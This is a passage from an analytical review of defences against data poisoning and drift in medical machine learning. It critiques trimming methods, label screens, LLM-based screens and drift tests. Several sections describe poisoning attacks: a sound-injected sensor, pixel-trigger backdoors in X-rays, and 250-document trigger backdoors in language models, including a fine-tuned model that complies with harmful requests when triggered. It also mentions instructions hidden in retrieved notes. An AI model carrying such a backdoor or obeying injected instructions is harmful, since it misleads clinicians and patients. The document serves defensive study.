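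In the experiments, TRIM did better than its guarantee requires. On the warfarin, loan and house-price data, its squared error stayed within 1% of the error of a model trained on clean data. TRIM took 0.02 seconds on the warfarin data, while RONI, which tests one record at a time, took nearly 15 seconds. In one test, RONI left the model 18% worse than it was with no defence. This fits RONI's known weakness against false records that each do little harm, as these did.

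These tests favoured TRIM because Jagielski and colleagues gave it the exact number of false records and did not redesign the attack to get past it. They also used fixed datasets, although they give regular retraining as a reason to worry about poisoning. A system that updated every quarter could take in a small shift like the one from 30 to 31.8 each time.

### Estimating how much to remove

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, showed that TRIM leaves false records in if the guess at their number is too low, and removes genuine records, so that the model loses information, if the guess is too high. Their own method, iTrim, runs TRIM several times with different guesses and tracks how the average squared error on the kept records changes.

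In the example with the 90, this error is 501.7 when TRIM removes nothing, 2.0 when it removes one record and 1.25 when it removes two. The sharp bend after one record suggests that one record was false. In the example with the two values of 34, when TRIM starts from the overall average, the corresponding errors are 4.7, 3.6 and 3.0. There is no clear bend, so iTrim has little basis for estimating how many records are false.

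As Müller and colleagues state the rule, iTrim chooses the first guess whose error differs from the previous guess's error by less than a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the rule would remove two records in the example with the 90, one more than necessary. It also can never choose zero, because zero has no previous guess to compare with. It would therefore remove some honest records even from a clean batch, starting with those that fit the model worst.

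Müller and colleagues tested iTrim on the warfarin data with 2% false records. The dataset had 59 contributors, so 2% is roughly what an average contributor supplied. Their attacker knew nothing about the model and had only a separate sample of patients. The attack copied the records of patients whose doses were near one end of the allowed range and moved each dose to the opposite end. The table gives the average error in the predicted dose, in mg a week.

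| Model | Clean data | 2% false records | 2% false records, with iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |

The largest increase was 32%, for LASSO, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 31%. Müller and colleagues call a dose acceptable if it is within 20% of the correct one. Without a defence, the number of patients with an acceptable dose fell by 21% in the median model. With iTrim, the median fall was zero, but the number still fell by about 3% for support vector regression.

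Huber regression hardly needed iTrim. Ordinary regression squares every error, so one huge error can dominate the fit. Huber regression limits the influence of any error above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 3 mg, it would estimate 30.6 in the example with the 90, compared with 40 for the plain average. But in the example with the two values of 34, it would estimate 31.17, no better than the plain average.

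Huber regression did badly in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments. On house prices, an attacked ridge model's error was more than three times as large with Huber regression as with no defence. In Müller and colleagues' attack, the false doses contradicted those of similar patients, so they had large residuals. Jagielski and colleagues' attacker could also choose unusual combinations of characteristics. A false patient record unlike any other can pull the model towards itself until its residual is small, and Huber regression does not prevent this.

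The warfarin results for iTrim therefore come from an attack that is easy to detect from residuals. The experiment did not test false doses designed to avoid the bend that iTrim looks for, and it used a fixed dataset. In a wider test on 26 datasets, iTrim beat TRIM when TRIM had to assume that 14% of records were false, especially when the real share was much lower. iTrim took an average of 1.6 minutes per dataset, which is fast enough for a system that updates in batches.

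A hospital could also check its laboratory's INR results, which neither method uses, to see whether a recorded dose kept the patient's clotting in range. This works only if the attacker cannot alter those results too.

### Flipped labels

When the system predicts a diagnosis, an attacker can change only a record's label, for example from diabetes to no diabetes or from a malignant breast tumour to a benign one. The measurements are still genuine, so the screen has to check whether the label fits them. A simple method finds the most similar records and changes the label if most of them have a different one.

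This works well when the flips are random. Suppose the screen compares each record with nine neighbours whose labels should all be the same. If 10% of all labels are wrong, five or more of the nine will be wrong for only about one record in 1,100. If 30% are wrong, this happens for about one record in ten.

An attacker can do much better by concentrating the flips. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records, including 150 from young patients with the same uncommon form of diabetes, who resemble one another more than they resemble anyone else. The attacker flips 100 of those 150 labels, or 1% of the total. For a typical patient in this group, about six of the nine neighbours now have the false label. The screen therefore leaves most of the false labels in place and changes most of the 50 correct labels to the false one.

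Even without an attacker, the screen could overwrite a correct diagnosis of a rare disease if the nine neighbours have a more common one. Quarantining the record would at least preserve the original label.

### Language models as screens for wearable data

Most trained screens need many labelled examples, which a hospital may not have for a new device. In *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried general-purpose language models instead. They took motion data from phones and watches, labelled with activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs, and flipped the labels. They then gave each stretch of 100 or 500 readings to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Gemini, and prompted the model to act as an expert, reason step by step, decide whether the label was false and suggest the right one.

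The prompts contained zero, one or three examples of each activity. The detection score is the share of false labels that the model flagged. The repair score is the share of those flagged labels for which it suggested the correct activity. The ranges cover three datasets.

| Language model | Examples per activity | Detection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0.83–0.97 | 0.13–0.28 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.16–0.32 |
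| GPT-4 | 0 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.83–0.97 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |
| GPT-4 and Gemini | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All three | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The detection scores provide very little information because every label in the test was false. A program that answered "false" every time, without reading the data, would score 1.00. Mithsara and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test clean records, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. When false records are rare, a screen is of little use without a known false-alarm rate, as the earlier alarm counts showed.

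The repair scores are more informative, because the model has to choose among several activities. Without examples, GPT-3.5 and Gemini usually detected an error but rarely gave the right answer. Even the perfect scores are uncertain, because each dataset had only 30 label swaps. A screen that fails 10% of the time would still get all 30 right about 4% of the time.

At least one perfect score also conflicts with the detailed results. In the tests with one example per activity, sensor data from someone climbing stairs was falsely labeled "downstairs". GPT-4 and Gemini both flagged the label but changed it to "walking", yet the summary gives both models a repair score of 1.00 on that dataset. A learning system would have received a new wrong label that had supposedly passed a check.

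Mithsara and colleagues' procedure also allows the language model to return corrected data, though they scored only the labels. Changing the data is riskier than changing a label, which leaves the readings intact. A language model cannot determine what the sensor should have measured, so it can only supply plausible readings. Glucose sensors, for instance, sometimes fail in use. If one failed overnight, the language model might fill the gap with an ordinary night's readings even though the patient's blood sugar had fallen dangerously low. The learning system would then train on invented measurements, which would probably pass an outlier screen because they look ordinary.

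It would be safer to keep the original readings, mark any repair as a suggestion and leave the record out of the update until a person decides what to do with it. The language model's explanation could help that person because it describes the expected pattern and how the readings differ from it.

Speed and privacy are further problems. Mithsara and colleagues rate the delay of their method as moderate to high, because the method sends each stretch of data to a remote server and the language model writes out its reasoning. For comparison, they trained a nearest-neighbour program on 40,915 samples per activity. It identified every activity correctly on two of the three datasets and took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per test. The language models' advantage is that they need only a few examples.

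A delay of some seconds would not matter for a monthly update, but the number of requests might. If a sensor takes 50 readings a second, 100 readings last two seconds, so one patient generates 43,200 requests a day. Mithsara and colleagues express the risk of a leak as

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

where p is the chance that someone intercepts a single request and m is the number of requests. Even if p is one in a million, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% per patient per day. Checking only the records that a cheaper screen has already flagged would reduce both the cost and the risk.

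Mithsara and colleagues flipped labels at random and between similar activities, but did not design any flips to fool the language models. They tested fixed stretches of recorded data and did not retrain an activity model on the repaired labels, so the effect of the repairs on a learning system is unknown.

### Poisoning through the sensor

An attacker may not need access to any records to poison a learning system. In *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024) poisoned one by playing sound at its motion sensor. The sensor was on a cooling fan that stood in for a factory machine, not on a medical device. The system ran on a PC, although its learning method suits small devices.

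The learner in this experiment, unlike those in the warfarin and wearable experiments, updated itself from a stream of readings. It was a small neural network that learned to reproduce the fan's normal vibration, adjusting to each new reading without storing the old ones. It later reported a fault when it could not reproduce a vibration well.

Some machines have several normal modes, so the system also had a drift detector that compared the average of recent data with that of the training data. If the two moved far enough apart, the system trained another small network on the new data. It judged each vibration using the network that reproduced that vibration best.

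Ino and colleagues used sound to attack the system during the training phase, while a healthy fan was running. The sound made the sensor report vibrations like those of a fan with a weight stuck to one blade. The drift detector registered a change, and the system trained a second network on the false vibrations. When the unbalanced fan later ran, this network reproduced its vibration well and the system reported no fault. Without the attack, the system had correctly reported a fault.

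The drift detector worked as designed, but the system treated every change as a new kind of normal. The system accepts data that match any one of its networks well, so each extra network can only widen what it accepts. A heart monitor that learned a patient's normal rhythms this way could come to accept a dangerous one, whether the cause was an attacker, a loose electrode or an illness that began during the training phase. It would be safer for a drift alarm to quarantine the new data than to start training on them.

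Ino and colleagues tested no defence, so their attacker had no screen to evade. Encrypting the data or checking which device sent them would not have stopped the attack, because the false readings came from the genuine sensor. A second sensor that works on a different principle might have stopped it. The sound imitated an unbalanced blade in the motion sensor's output, but a camera pointed at the fan would still have shown it running normally. Hospital monitors can often make a similar check by measuring the pulse from both the heart's electrical signal and a light sensor on the finger. If the two measurements disagree, the system can quarantine the readings.

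## Experiments on medical images and text

A hospital can check a pulse reading against a second sensor, but it often has no second image to compare with an X-ray or biopsy slide, and individual pixels have no normal range. Screening methods for images therefore tend to rely on the model that is about to be updated, measuring how far a new image lies from the training images and how confident the model's prediction is.

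### A kidney model that screens its own training images

In *Robust by Design*, Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026) built such a screen for images of lupus nephritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the kidneys. Treatment depends on whether the damage to the kidney's filters is proliferative, which roughly means that cells have multiplied inside them. The dataset has 9,674 image patches of these filters from Cologne, Stanford and Chicago. One kidney pathologist labelled 1,907 of them proliferative and 7,767 non-proliferative. Daouk and colleagues used 85% of the patches for training and 13.5% for testing, and kept the other 1.5%, about 145 patches, to serve as new images.

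The model consists of five copies of a network, each trained on a different four fifths of the training images. Each network turns an image into a list of features, and the screen compares these with the average features of the training images. A new image has to pass four limits:

1. Its straight-line distance from the average is no greater than the 80th percentile for the training images.
2. Its Mahalanobis distance is no greater than the 80th percentile either.
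3. Its cosine similarity to the average, which measures whether the two feature lists point the same way, is at least the 20th percentile.
4. The entropy of the model's prediction is below about 0.247.

Entropy measures uncertainty. If p is the probability that the model gives to one of the two answers, then

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 0.693 when it gives each answer 50%. A limit of 0.247 requires a confidence of at least 93%, assuming natural logarithms. To get a stable value of p, the screen averages 250 predictions per image, 50 from each of the five networks, with a random part of the network switched off each time. On the test set, a wrong prediction had higher entropy than a correct one in about 84% of pairs, so the measure is useful but far from perfect.

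When an image passes, the system adds it to the training data with the label the model predicted. It then retrains the networks and accepts the new version only if AUC, accuracy, sensitivity and specificity have each fallen by no more than 5% and the entropy limit has risen by no more than 5%.

### What the five retrainings tested

Daouk and colleagues retrained the model five times, adding one new image each time. AUC stayed at 0.92 and accuracy at 89%, and they conclude that the framework prevents performance from degrading. But this result was almost inevitable, because the new images came from the same collection as the old ones, so there was no drift, and adding one image to the roughly 6,600 used to train each network makes little difference. The experiment included no blurred, mislabelled or poisoned images, so it did not test whether the four limits or the 5% rule could stop them.

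The detailed results are also less reassuring than the summary. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| Image added | Proliferative patches found, out of 257 | New entropy limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | 0.247 |
| 6 | 154 | 0.032 |
| 28 | 157 | 0.165 |
| 57 | 156 | 0.200 |
| 62 | 156 | 0.237 |
| 70 | 155 | 0.024 |

The original model missed 37% of the proliferative patches, and every retrained version missed more. Accuracy held steady because the retrained versions did slightly better on the non-proliferative patches, which are four times as common. The 5% rule is relative, so it allows sensitivity to fall from 62.6% to 59.5%. All five versions passed, though the one trained with image 6 was two patches away from failing. If each version had become the baseline for the next, the losses could have accumulated.

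The loss of four to seven patches is more likely to have come from the retraining itself than from one image, since networks trained twice on the same data rarely end up identical. Retraining several times with no new image would have shown how much the results vary by chance, but the paper reports no such control. Without it, we can't tell how strict a 5% tolerance is.

The entropy limit fell by between 4% and 90%, which the rule permits because it only caps increases. After image 70, the limit of 0.024 would require a confidence of 99.6%. If the system used that limit for the next round, it would reject image 57, which had passed the original limit by a wide margin.

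### Why confident cases teach so little

Suppose a network continues training from its current parameters with cross-entropy loss. For each image, the push on the network's output for the labelled class is

push = 1 − p

where p is the probability that the network already gives to that label. Image 28 had an entropy of 0.002, which means a confidence of about 99.98%, so its push is 0.0002. An image right at the entropy limit has a push of 0.07. If the network were 93% confident in the wrong answer and a pathologist supplied the right one, the push would be 0.93. The screen admits the images with the smallest push and leaves out the pathologist. When the network is confidently wrong, the image goes in under the wrong label and makes the mistake slightly more entrenched.

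The distance limits are also a problem, because they would reject at least 20% of the ordinary training images, and up to 60% if each limit excluded different images. The rejected images may not be a random sample. The paper describes the screen as measuring distance from a single average over both classes. Because 80% of the training images are non-proliferative, that average is about four times as far from the centre of the proliferative class as from the centre of the non-proliferative class. If the two classes are well separated, the closest 80% of images could be almost entirely non-proliferative. Using a separate average for each class would avoid this.

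Daouk and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may reject unusual cases, and suggest that people could review the rejected cases so that the model eventually learns from them. I can't see another solution for a screen of this kind. Loosening the limits admits more of both the useful and the faulty images, because the screen has no other information to tell them apart.

One advantage of using the model's own labels is that an attacker who can only send images cannot attach false labels to them. The attacker might still create a backdoor by adding a small mark to many clearly non-proliferative patches. A model that has never learned to respond to the mark would probably give these patches ordinary features and a confident, correct label, so they would pass all four limits. After training on enough of them, the model could come to treat the mark as a sign of non-proliferative tissue.

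### Withholding a prediction

A system can also abstain, leaving an unfamiliar case to a clinician instead of making a prediction. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, tested this on glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted which weeks would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar. It learned from about 11,300 patient-weeks, which arrived in six batches in date order.

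For each new week x, the system computes the average distance to the k most similar weeks in the training data:

d(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖x − x_j‖

The system withholds its prediction if d(x) is above a limit. Bilionis and colleagues set this limit so that the system abstains in at most 5% of cases. Accuracy on the remaining weeks generally improved. In several of the four datasets, many of the patients for whom the system abstained also had predictions that changed from one retraining to the next.

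Abstention protects the patient from an unreliable prediction but does not keep corrupted data out of training. The formula for full retraining includes every past batch, even those from weeks when the system abstained, so a corrupted week could go to a clinician for review and still enter the next update. The 5% budget would also be too small for a large fault. If a bad sensor batch corrupted 20% of the weeks, the system could withhold at most a quarter of them.

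The rule affected some groups of children more than others. In lower-income households, 8.4% of children had more than a tenth of their weeks withheld, compared with 5.3% in higher-income households. The figures were 7.9% for younger children and 4.8% for older ones. (The paper's text states that boys were more affected than girls, but its table shows 5.9% for boys and 6.8% for girls.) If a hospital used the same rule to keep weeks out of training, the model would learn least about the children whose data least resembled what it had already been trained on.

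The clinician's review offers a way to avoid this, because an unfamiliar case can enter the update once the clinician has checked it and recorded the correct label.

### Backdoors in chest X-rays

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested the two feature-based backdoor screens described earlier on 4,708 chest X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. The attack added a white 3-by-3-pixel square to X-rays showing pneumonia and changed their labels to normal. When 1% of the images (about 47) were poisoned, adding the square to new pneumonia X-rays made the model classify 98.9% of them as normal. Accuracy on clean X-rays was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% without the attack.

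Activation clustering caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned X-rays on average at every poisoning rate tested (1%, 5% and 10%). It raised no false alarms in five runs on the unpoisoned set. The spectral score had an AUC of 0.94 at 5% poisoning, but in one run the 235 images with the highest scores included only about 73 of the 235 poisoned ones.

Tamang combined the two methods by averaging an image's spectral rank with its clustering flag, which beat the spectral score alone. In the one run reported in detail, flagging an image only when both methods agreed cut detection from 100% to 61.7% without reducing false alarms, because there were none to remove.

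Both methods then failed on CIFAR-10, the collection of small everyday pictures from the earlier experiments. With 10% of the data poisoned, the trigger worked 97.2% of the time, while clustering flagged nothing at all and the spectral score had an AUC of 0.545, barely better than guessing. The share of false images within the target class probably explains this. If p is the share of the whole dataset that the attacker poisons and q is the share that already had the target label, the false share of that class is

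c = p / (q + p)

The label "normal" applied to 25.8% of the X-rays, so c, the poisoned share of the class, was 28% at the highest poisoning rate. Each CIFAR-10 class has 10% of the images, so c was 50%. Tamang's clustering screen ignores a class if its smaller cluster holds more than 35% of the class's images, so it does not report an attack that fills half the class.

Tamang does not explain why the spectral score fails, but the score's formula suggests a reason. Suppose the clean and false images form two groups a distance D apart, and c is the fraction of images that are false. The class average is then cD from the clean group and (1 − c)D from the false one. When c is small, the false images are much farther from the average and get higher scores. When c is 50%, both groups are equally far from the average, and the score can't separate them because it doesn't depend on which side an image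 is on.

If the clusters match the real groups, the same arithmetic shows that the 35% rule would start to miss attacks at a poisoning rate of 13.9% for the X-rays, 5.4% for CIFAR-10, and only 0.54% for a diagnosis that makes up 1% of the records. An attacker who wants to hide a disease usually needs the label "normal", which is common, so the rule protects better against that attack than against one that produces false diagnoses of a rare disease.

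Like *SAGE*, *SCR* (2026) compares images with verified clean ones, so it does not require poisoned images to be a minority. It reports catching at least 98% of poisoned images in every test on three general, non-medical image collections, with an average false-alarm rate below 2%. It removed nothing from the unpoisoned sets. Every older screening method in the comparison failed against at least one attack on each collection.

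Detection rates also depend on how much of the data is poisoned. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) notes that the original tests of earlier detectors used much higher poisoning rates than its own main test and reported much higher detection rates. When it raised its own poisoning rate to 10%, an existing detector caught 66% to 98% of attacks across four kinds of attack, and the improved version caught 88% to 100%. Tamang's screens, by contrast, did worse as the poisoning rate rose, so a maker would have to test at both low and high rates.

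### Wrong labels in medical images

Mislabelled images are probably much more common than backdoors. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, cite day-to-day error rates of 3–5% for radiologists, and disagreement between observers of nearly 25% on some tasks. Their method, ALED, looks for wrong labels in the features of a network that has already trained on them:

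1. Compute the features of every training image and reduce them to a few numbers, one of which is the position along the line joining the two class averages.
2. Fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class, using a method that resists outliers.
3. For each image, divide its likelihood under the other label by its likelihood under the given one.
4. Repeat steps 1–3 with different random reductions, average the likelihoods, and flag the image if the ratio is above 2.

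They changed 5% of the labels at random in four public datasets and compared ALED with confident learning, a popular method that relies on the network's predicted probabilities. These are the results for one pretrained network:

| Images | Wrong labels caught by confident learning | Wrong labels caught by ALED | Share of ALED's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 42% | 85% | 84% |
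| Blood cells | 29% | 91% | 96% |
| Retinas | 14% | 47% | 32% |
| Breast images | 0% | 7% | 29% |

The breast dataset had only 546 training images. About 27 were mislabelled, and ALED found roughly two of them. A hospital starting to collect images of a rare condition would have a similar problem. ALED's advantage also shrank when the networks had not first been trained on a large collection of pictures.

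Chaudhry and colleagues checked whether cleaning the data improved the model, a test that many detection papers leave out. With 10% of the X-ray labels wrong, removing the images that ALED flagged reduced errors on a clean test set by 33.8%, compared with 6.2% for confident learning. They argue that missing a wrong label often does more harm than discarding a correct one. Their argument is reasonable for a large dataset with many similar images, but less so for the retinal images, where ALED discarded two correct labels for every wrong one.

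Real labelling errors are often not random. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that programs produce many X-ray labels by searching the radiologist's written report for 14 common findings. Each label usually applies to the whole report, even if only one of its images shows the finding. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) write in *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning* that current text-mining methods overlook the uncertainty in phrases such as "maybe" and "not excluded".

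If a program reads "pneumonia not excluded" as pneumonia, it will make the same mistake on every similar report. The affected X-rays may resemble one another, and a network can learn the mistake as part of what pneumonia looks like. Chaudhry and colleagues tested ALED with random changes, which do not measure how well it handles such repeated mistakes. Zhang and colleagues use label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability, such as 0.7, rather than a definite yes. A learning system could also store the report sentence each label came from, so a reviewer can see how sure the radiologist was.

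Labels from clinicians' feedback need similar care. A doctor who clicks "agree" without looking at the image only returns the model's own prediction as a label, so the system has the same problem as the kidney model. Recording whether the doctor gave an opinion before seeing the prediction would help.

### Models that adapt while they answer

In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts itself to the unlabelled cases it is given before it produces its answers. It might adapt to a new scanner within one batch of images. This leaves almost no time for quarantine and no labels for testing the update.

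A common form changes only how the network rescales its features. For each feature, it subtracts the average m of the current batch and divides by the standard deviation s:

rescaled value = (x − m) / s

Suppose a feature that signals disease normally has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a patient has a value of 2. In a batch of 20 scans, one overexposed scan has a value of 20. If the other 19 are typical, the batch mean m rises to 1 and the standard deviation s to 4.47, so the patient's rescaled value falls from 2 to 0.22. The overexposed scan greatly weakens the signal of disease in another patient's scan, even if all the parameters carried over from earlier batches are correct.

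A batch with no faults can have the same effect. If all 20 scans come from patients with the disease and each has a value of 2, the average is 2 and every patient's rescaled value is 0. The model cannot distinguish an unusual group of patients from a scanner that reads too high. Blending in the stored statistics helps, but it also makes the model adapt more slowly to a scanner that has changed. In the example with the overexposed scan, giving the stored statistics 90% of the weight makes the patient's rescaled value 1.1.

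Another form of test-time adaptation adjusts the parameters to make the predictions less uncertain. Let a be the log-odds of disease, which is positive when the model favours disease and negative when it favours health. The slope of the entropy is

dH/da = −a · p(1 − p)

Reducing the entropy therefore always pushes a farther from zero, towards the answer the model already favours. This can help when the predictions are mostly right, but it also makes wrong predictions more confident. An entropy limit does not detect this problem, because a model that labels every scan normal with complete certainty has an entropy of 0.

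The safest arrangement is probably to screen each image against fixed limits first, leave suspect images out of the batch statistics, and restore the model's original parameters after each batch. A bad batch can then harm only the patients whose images are in it. The hospital can also run the locked version alongside and have a clinician review cases where the two versions disagree.

### False medical articles

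Language models learn from text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their training data can include billions of unchecked web pages. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a tiny part of that text contains medical falsehoods. They report, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which they generated for US$5.

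The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language benchmarks, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. A held-out test set of such questions would therefore not have detected the poisoning. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark results cannot be the main safety signal and recommends testing models directly on misinformation.

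Alber and colleagues' defence is a knowledge graph, a database of medical relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The program compares what the model writes with the relationships in the graph. It caught 91.9% of harmful outputs and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful outputs caught, R, with the share of alarms that are right, P:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so about one alarm in five was false. The share of false alarms would be higher if harmful outputs were rarer than in the test.

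This check screens the model's outputs, not its training data. It can stop a false statement from reaching a reader, but the model's parameters still contain what it learned from the false articles. It would protect learning only if a hospital files the model's drafts in patients' records and later trains on those records, because stopping a false draft would then keep it out of the next update.

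A hospital could run the same check on incoming text, but the graph would be of limited use for patient notes. It might contain the fact that a drug can raise potassium, but not whether this patient's potassium was 6.1 on Tuesday. The check could also reject a true statement about a new treatment because nobody had added it to the graph yet. If a program updates the graph by reading new papers, false papers could introduce errors. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could corrupt such graphs with generated text.

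An attacker may need fewer false articles to poison a model on some topics than on others. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* counts medical terms in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. Terms related to depression, stroke and blood pressure are among the most common, and the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. A few hundred false articles would be a much larger share of the text about a rarely mentioned drug than of the text about stroke.

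### 250 documents

Most earlier results express poisoning as a share ε of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that for one kind of backdoor in language models, the number of false documents matters much more than their share. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The main runs used 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

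Each false document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The backdoored models wrote normally when the trigger was absent, and they did not learn false medical facts or give dangerous advice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, a different trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor, and the speed depended on how the false documents had been spread through training.

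They also poisoned fine-tuning, the stage most like a hospital updating an existing model on its own notes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, learned to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of false examples needed to teach this exception. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

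Larger updates may therefore do little to protect a hospital's language model, although diluting the false records weakened the attack on the simulated robots. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on a million notes a year, and 250 false notes are enough to create a backdoor. Souly and colleagues measured that figure only for training from scratch. In this example, 0.025% of the notes are false, and a screen that wrongly flags 2% of clean notes would raise about 20,000 false alarms a year.

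However, a fixed number also means that the screen does not have to be perfect. If it catches a share s of the false notes, the attacker has to send about

250 / (1 − s)

to get 250 through. A screen that catches 95% raises this to 5,000 notes, assuming that the attacker cannot find out which ones pass. Souly and colleagues' own documents would be easy to catch, because random tokens look nothing like a clinical note. Fluent false notes, like Alber and colleagues' articles, would be harder.

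A hospital knows which account wrote each note, so it can limit how many notes from one account enter an update and quarantine the rest. This makes it difficult to send 5,000 notes, and the hospital doesn't have to read any of them. It also needs to check for copied text, because a phrase in a template could get past the limit if staff paste the template into thousands of notes from many different accounts.

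Attackers can also reach the notes through retrieval. Some systems look up documents while answering, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or clinical note that the system retrieves. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this attack as often more pressing than poisoning for tools already in use. The hidden instructions change the answer without changing any parameters. But if the answer goes into the patient's record under a doctor's name and the hospital later trains on that record, the hospital will count it as the doctor's own work when applying the limit on accounts. The record therefore has to show which sentences a model wrote and which documents it had retrieved.

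## Replays and simulations with hospital records

Most of the experiments so far added faults to a fixed dataset. Hospital data also change over time, as laboratories replace their tests, doctors order different ones and epidemics arrive. To test a screen against such changes, researchers feed years of past records to a monitor or an updating model in date order. At each step, the program has only the records available on that day. The researchers then compare the monitor's alarms with known events, or the model's predictions with what happened to the patients.

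Replays include real changes that nobody would think of simulating. However, researchers know about only some of the faults in old records, so they often can't tell a false alarm from a correct one. They also have to simulate how a model's advice would have changed patients' care, because the doctors in a replay never saw the advice.

Even the dates can be hard to get. MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, shifts each patient's dates to between 2100 and 2200 to protect privacy. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues needed a special agreement to get the real years for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019). They point out that earlier studies of this collection mixed all the years together, so they could not have detected a model getting worse over time.

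### Tests on a whole batch

The simplest batch tests count out-of-range or missing values. If 10% of a day's creatinine results are above 20 mg/dL, compared with almost none on other days, a range check can hold the whole day's results and point staff to a unit error. Counting missing values is just as informative. Suppose 30% of patients normally have a certain blood test, but only 20% of the next 500 do. The standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the fall is nearly five standard errors. This check has to run before any software fills in the missing values.

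A two-sample test compares the new batch with reference data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one measurement at a time, using the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

D = max over x of | F_ref(x) − F_new(x) |

Here F(x) is the share of values at or below x. Outlier screens mostly miss the analyser that reads half a standard deviation (0.1 mg/dL) too high, but if the values are normally distributed, the largest gap between the two F(x) curves is 0.197. With 500 results in each group, a gap above 0.086 is significant at the 5% level, so the test would almost certainly detect the fault. With 100 in each group, the gap must exceed 0.192, and the test could easily miss the fault.

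For a model with 91 inputs, running this test on each input at the 5% level produces between four and five false alarms per batch on average. The test also misses changes in how measurements relate to each other, such as creatinine and urea no longer rising together.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole records. It uses a similarity score k, which is close to 1 for two records that are much alike and close to 0 for two that are not:

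MMD² = (average k within the old batch) + (average k within the new batch) − 2 × (average k between the batches)

If the averages are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.10. To test whether this is more than chance, the program pools the two batches, splits them at random and recalculates MMD², perhaps a thousand times. If 8 of 1,000 random splits give a value at least as high as the real one, the p-value is about 0.008.

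Images have too many pixels for this to work well on them directly, so a network first reduces each image to a short list of numbers. Another option is to compare the model's own predictions for the two batches. This needs no labels and is mostly insensitive to changes that don't affect the model's answers.

None of these tests detects a change in which label goes with a given input. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes this kind of change from changes in the inputs and in how common a disease is. If a hospital changes how it codes kidney disease, the same blood results get different labels, but the inputs and the model's predictions stay the same. The hospital therefore also has to monitor the labels, for instance by tracking the share of patients who get each diagnosis.

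### Control charts and the cost of waiting

A control chart tracks one number from batch to batch, such as the average creatinine or the share of missing values. The simplest chart raises an alarm when a batch is more than three standard deviations from normal. The CUSUM chart, which failed to find the stealthy attacks on simulated robots, adds up smaller differences:

S_new = max(0, S_old + z − 0.5)

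Here z is how far the batch average lies above its usual value, measured in standard deviations of batch averages. The 0.5 is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up, and the alarm goes off when S reaches 5.

A steady shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 to S with each batch, so S reaches 5 after ten batches. With random variation included, the average wait is 10.4 batches. A pair of charts, one for each direction, gives a false alarm about once in 465 batches. Ten batches take ten days if the system updates daily and two and a half years if it updates quarterly. A system that updates on every batch will have learned from all ten by then.

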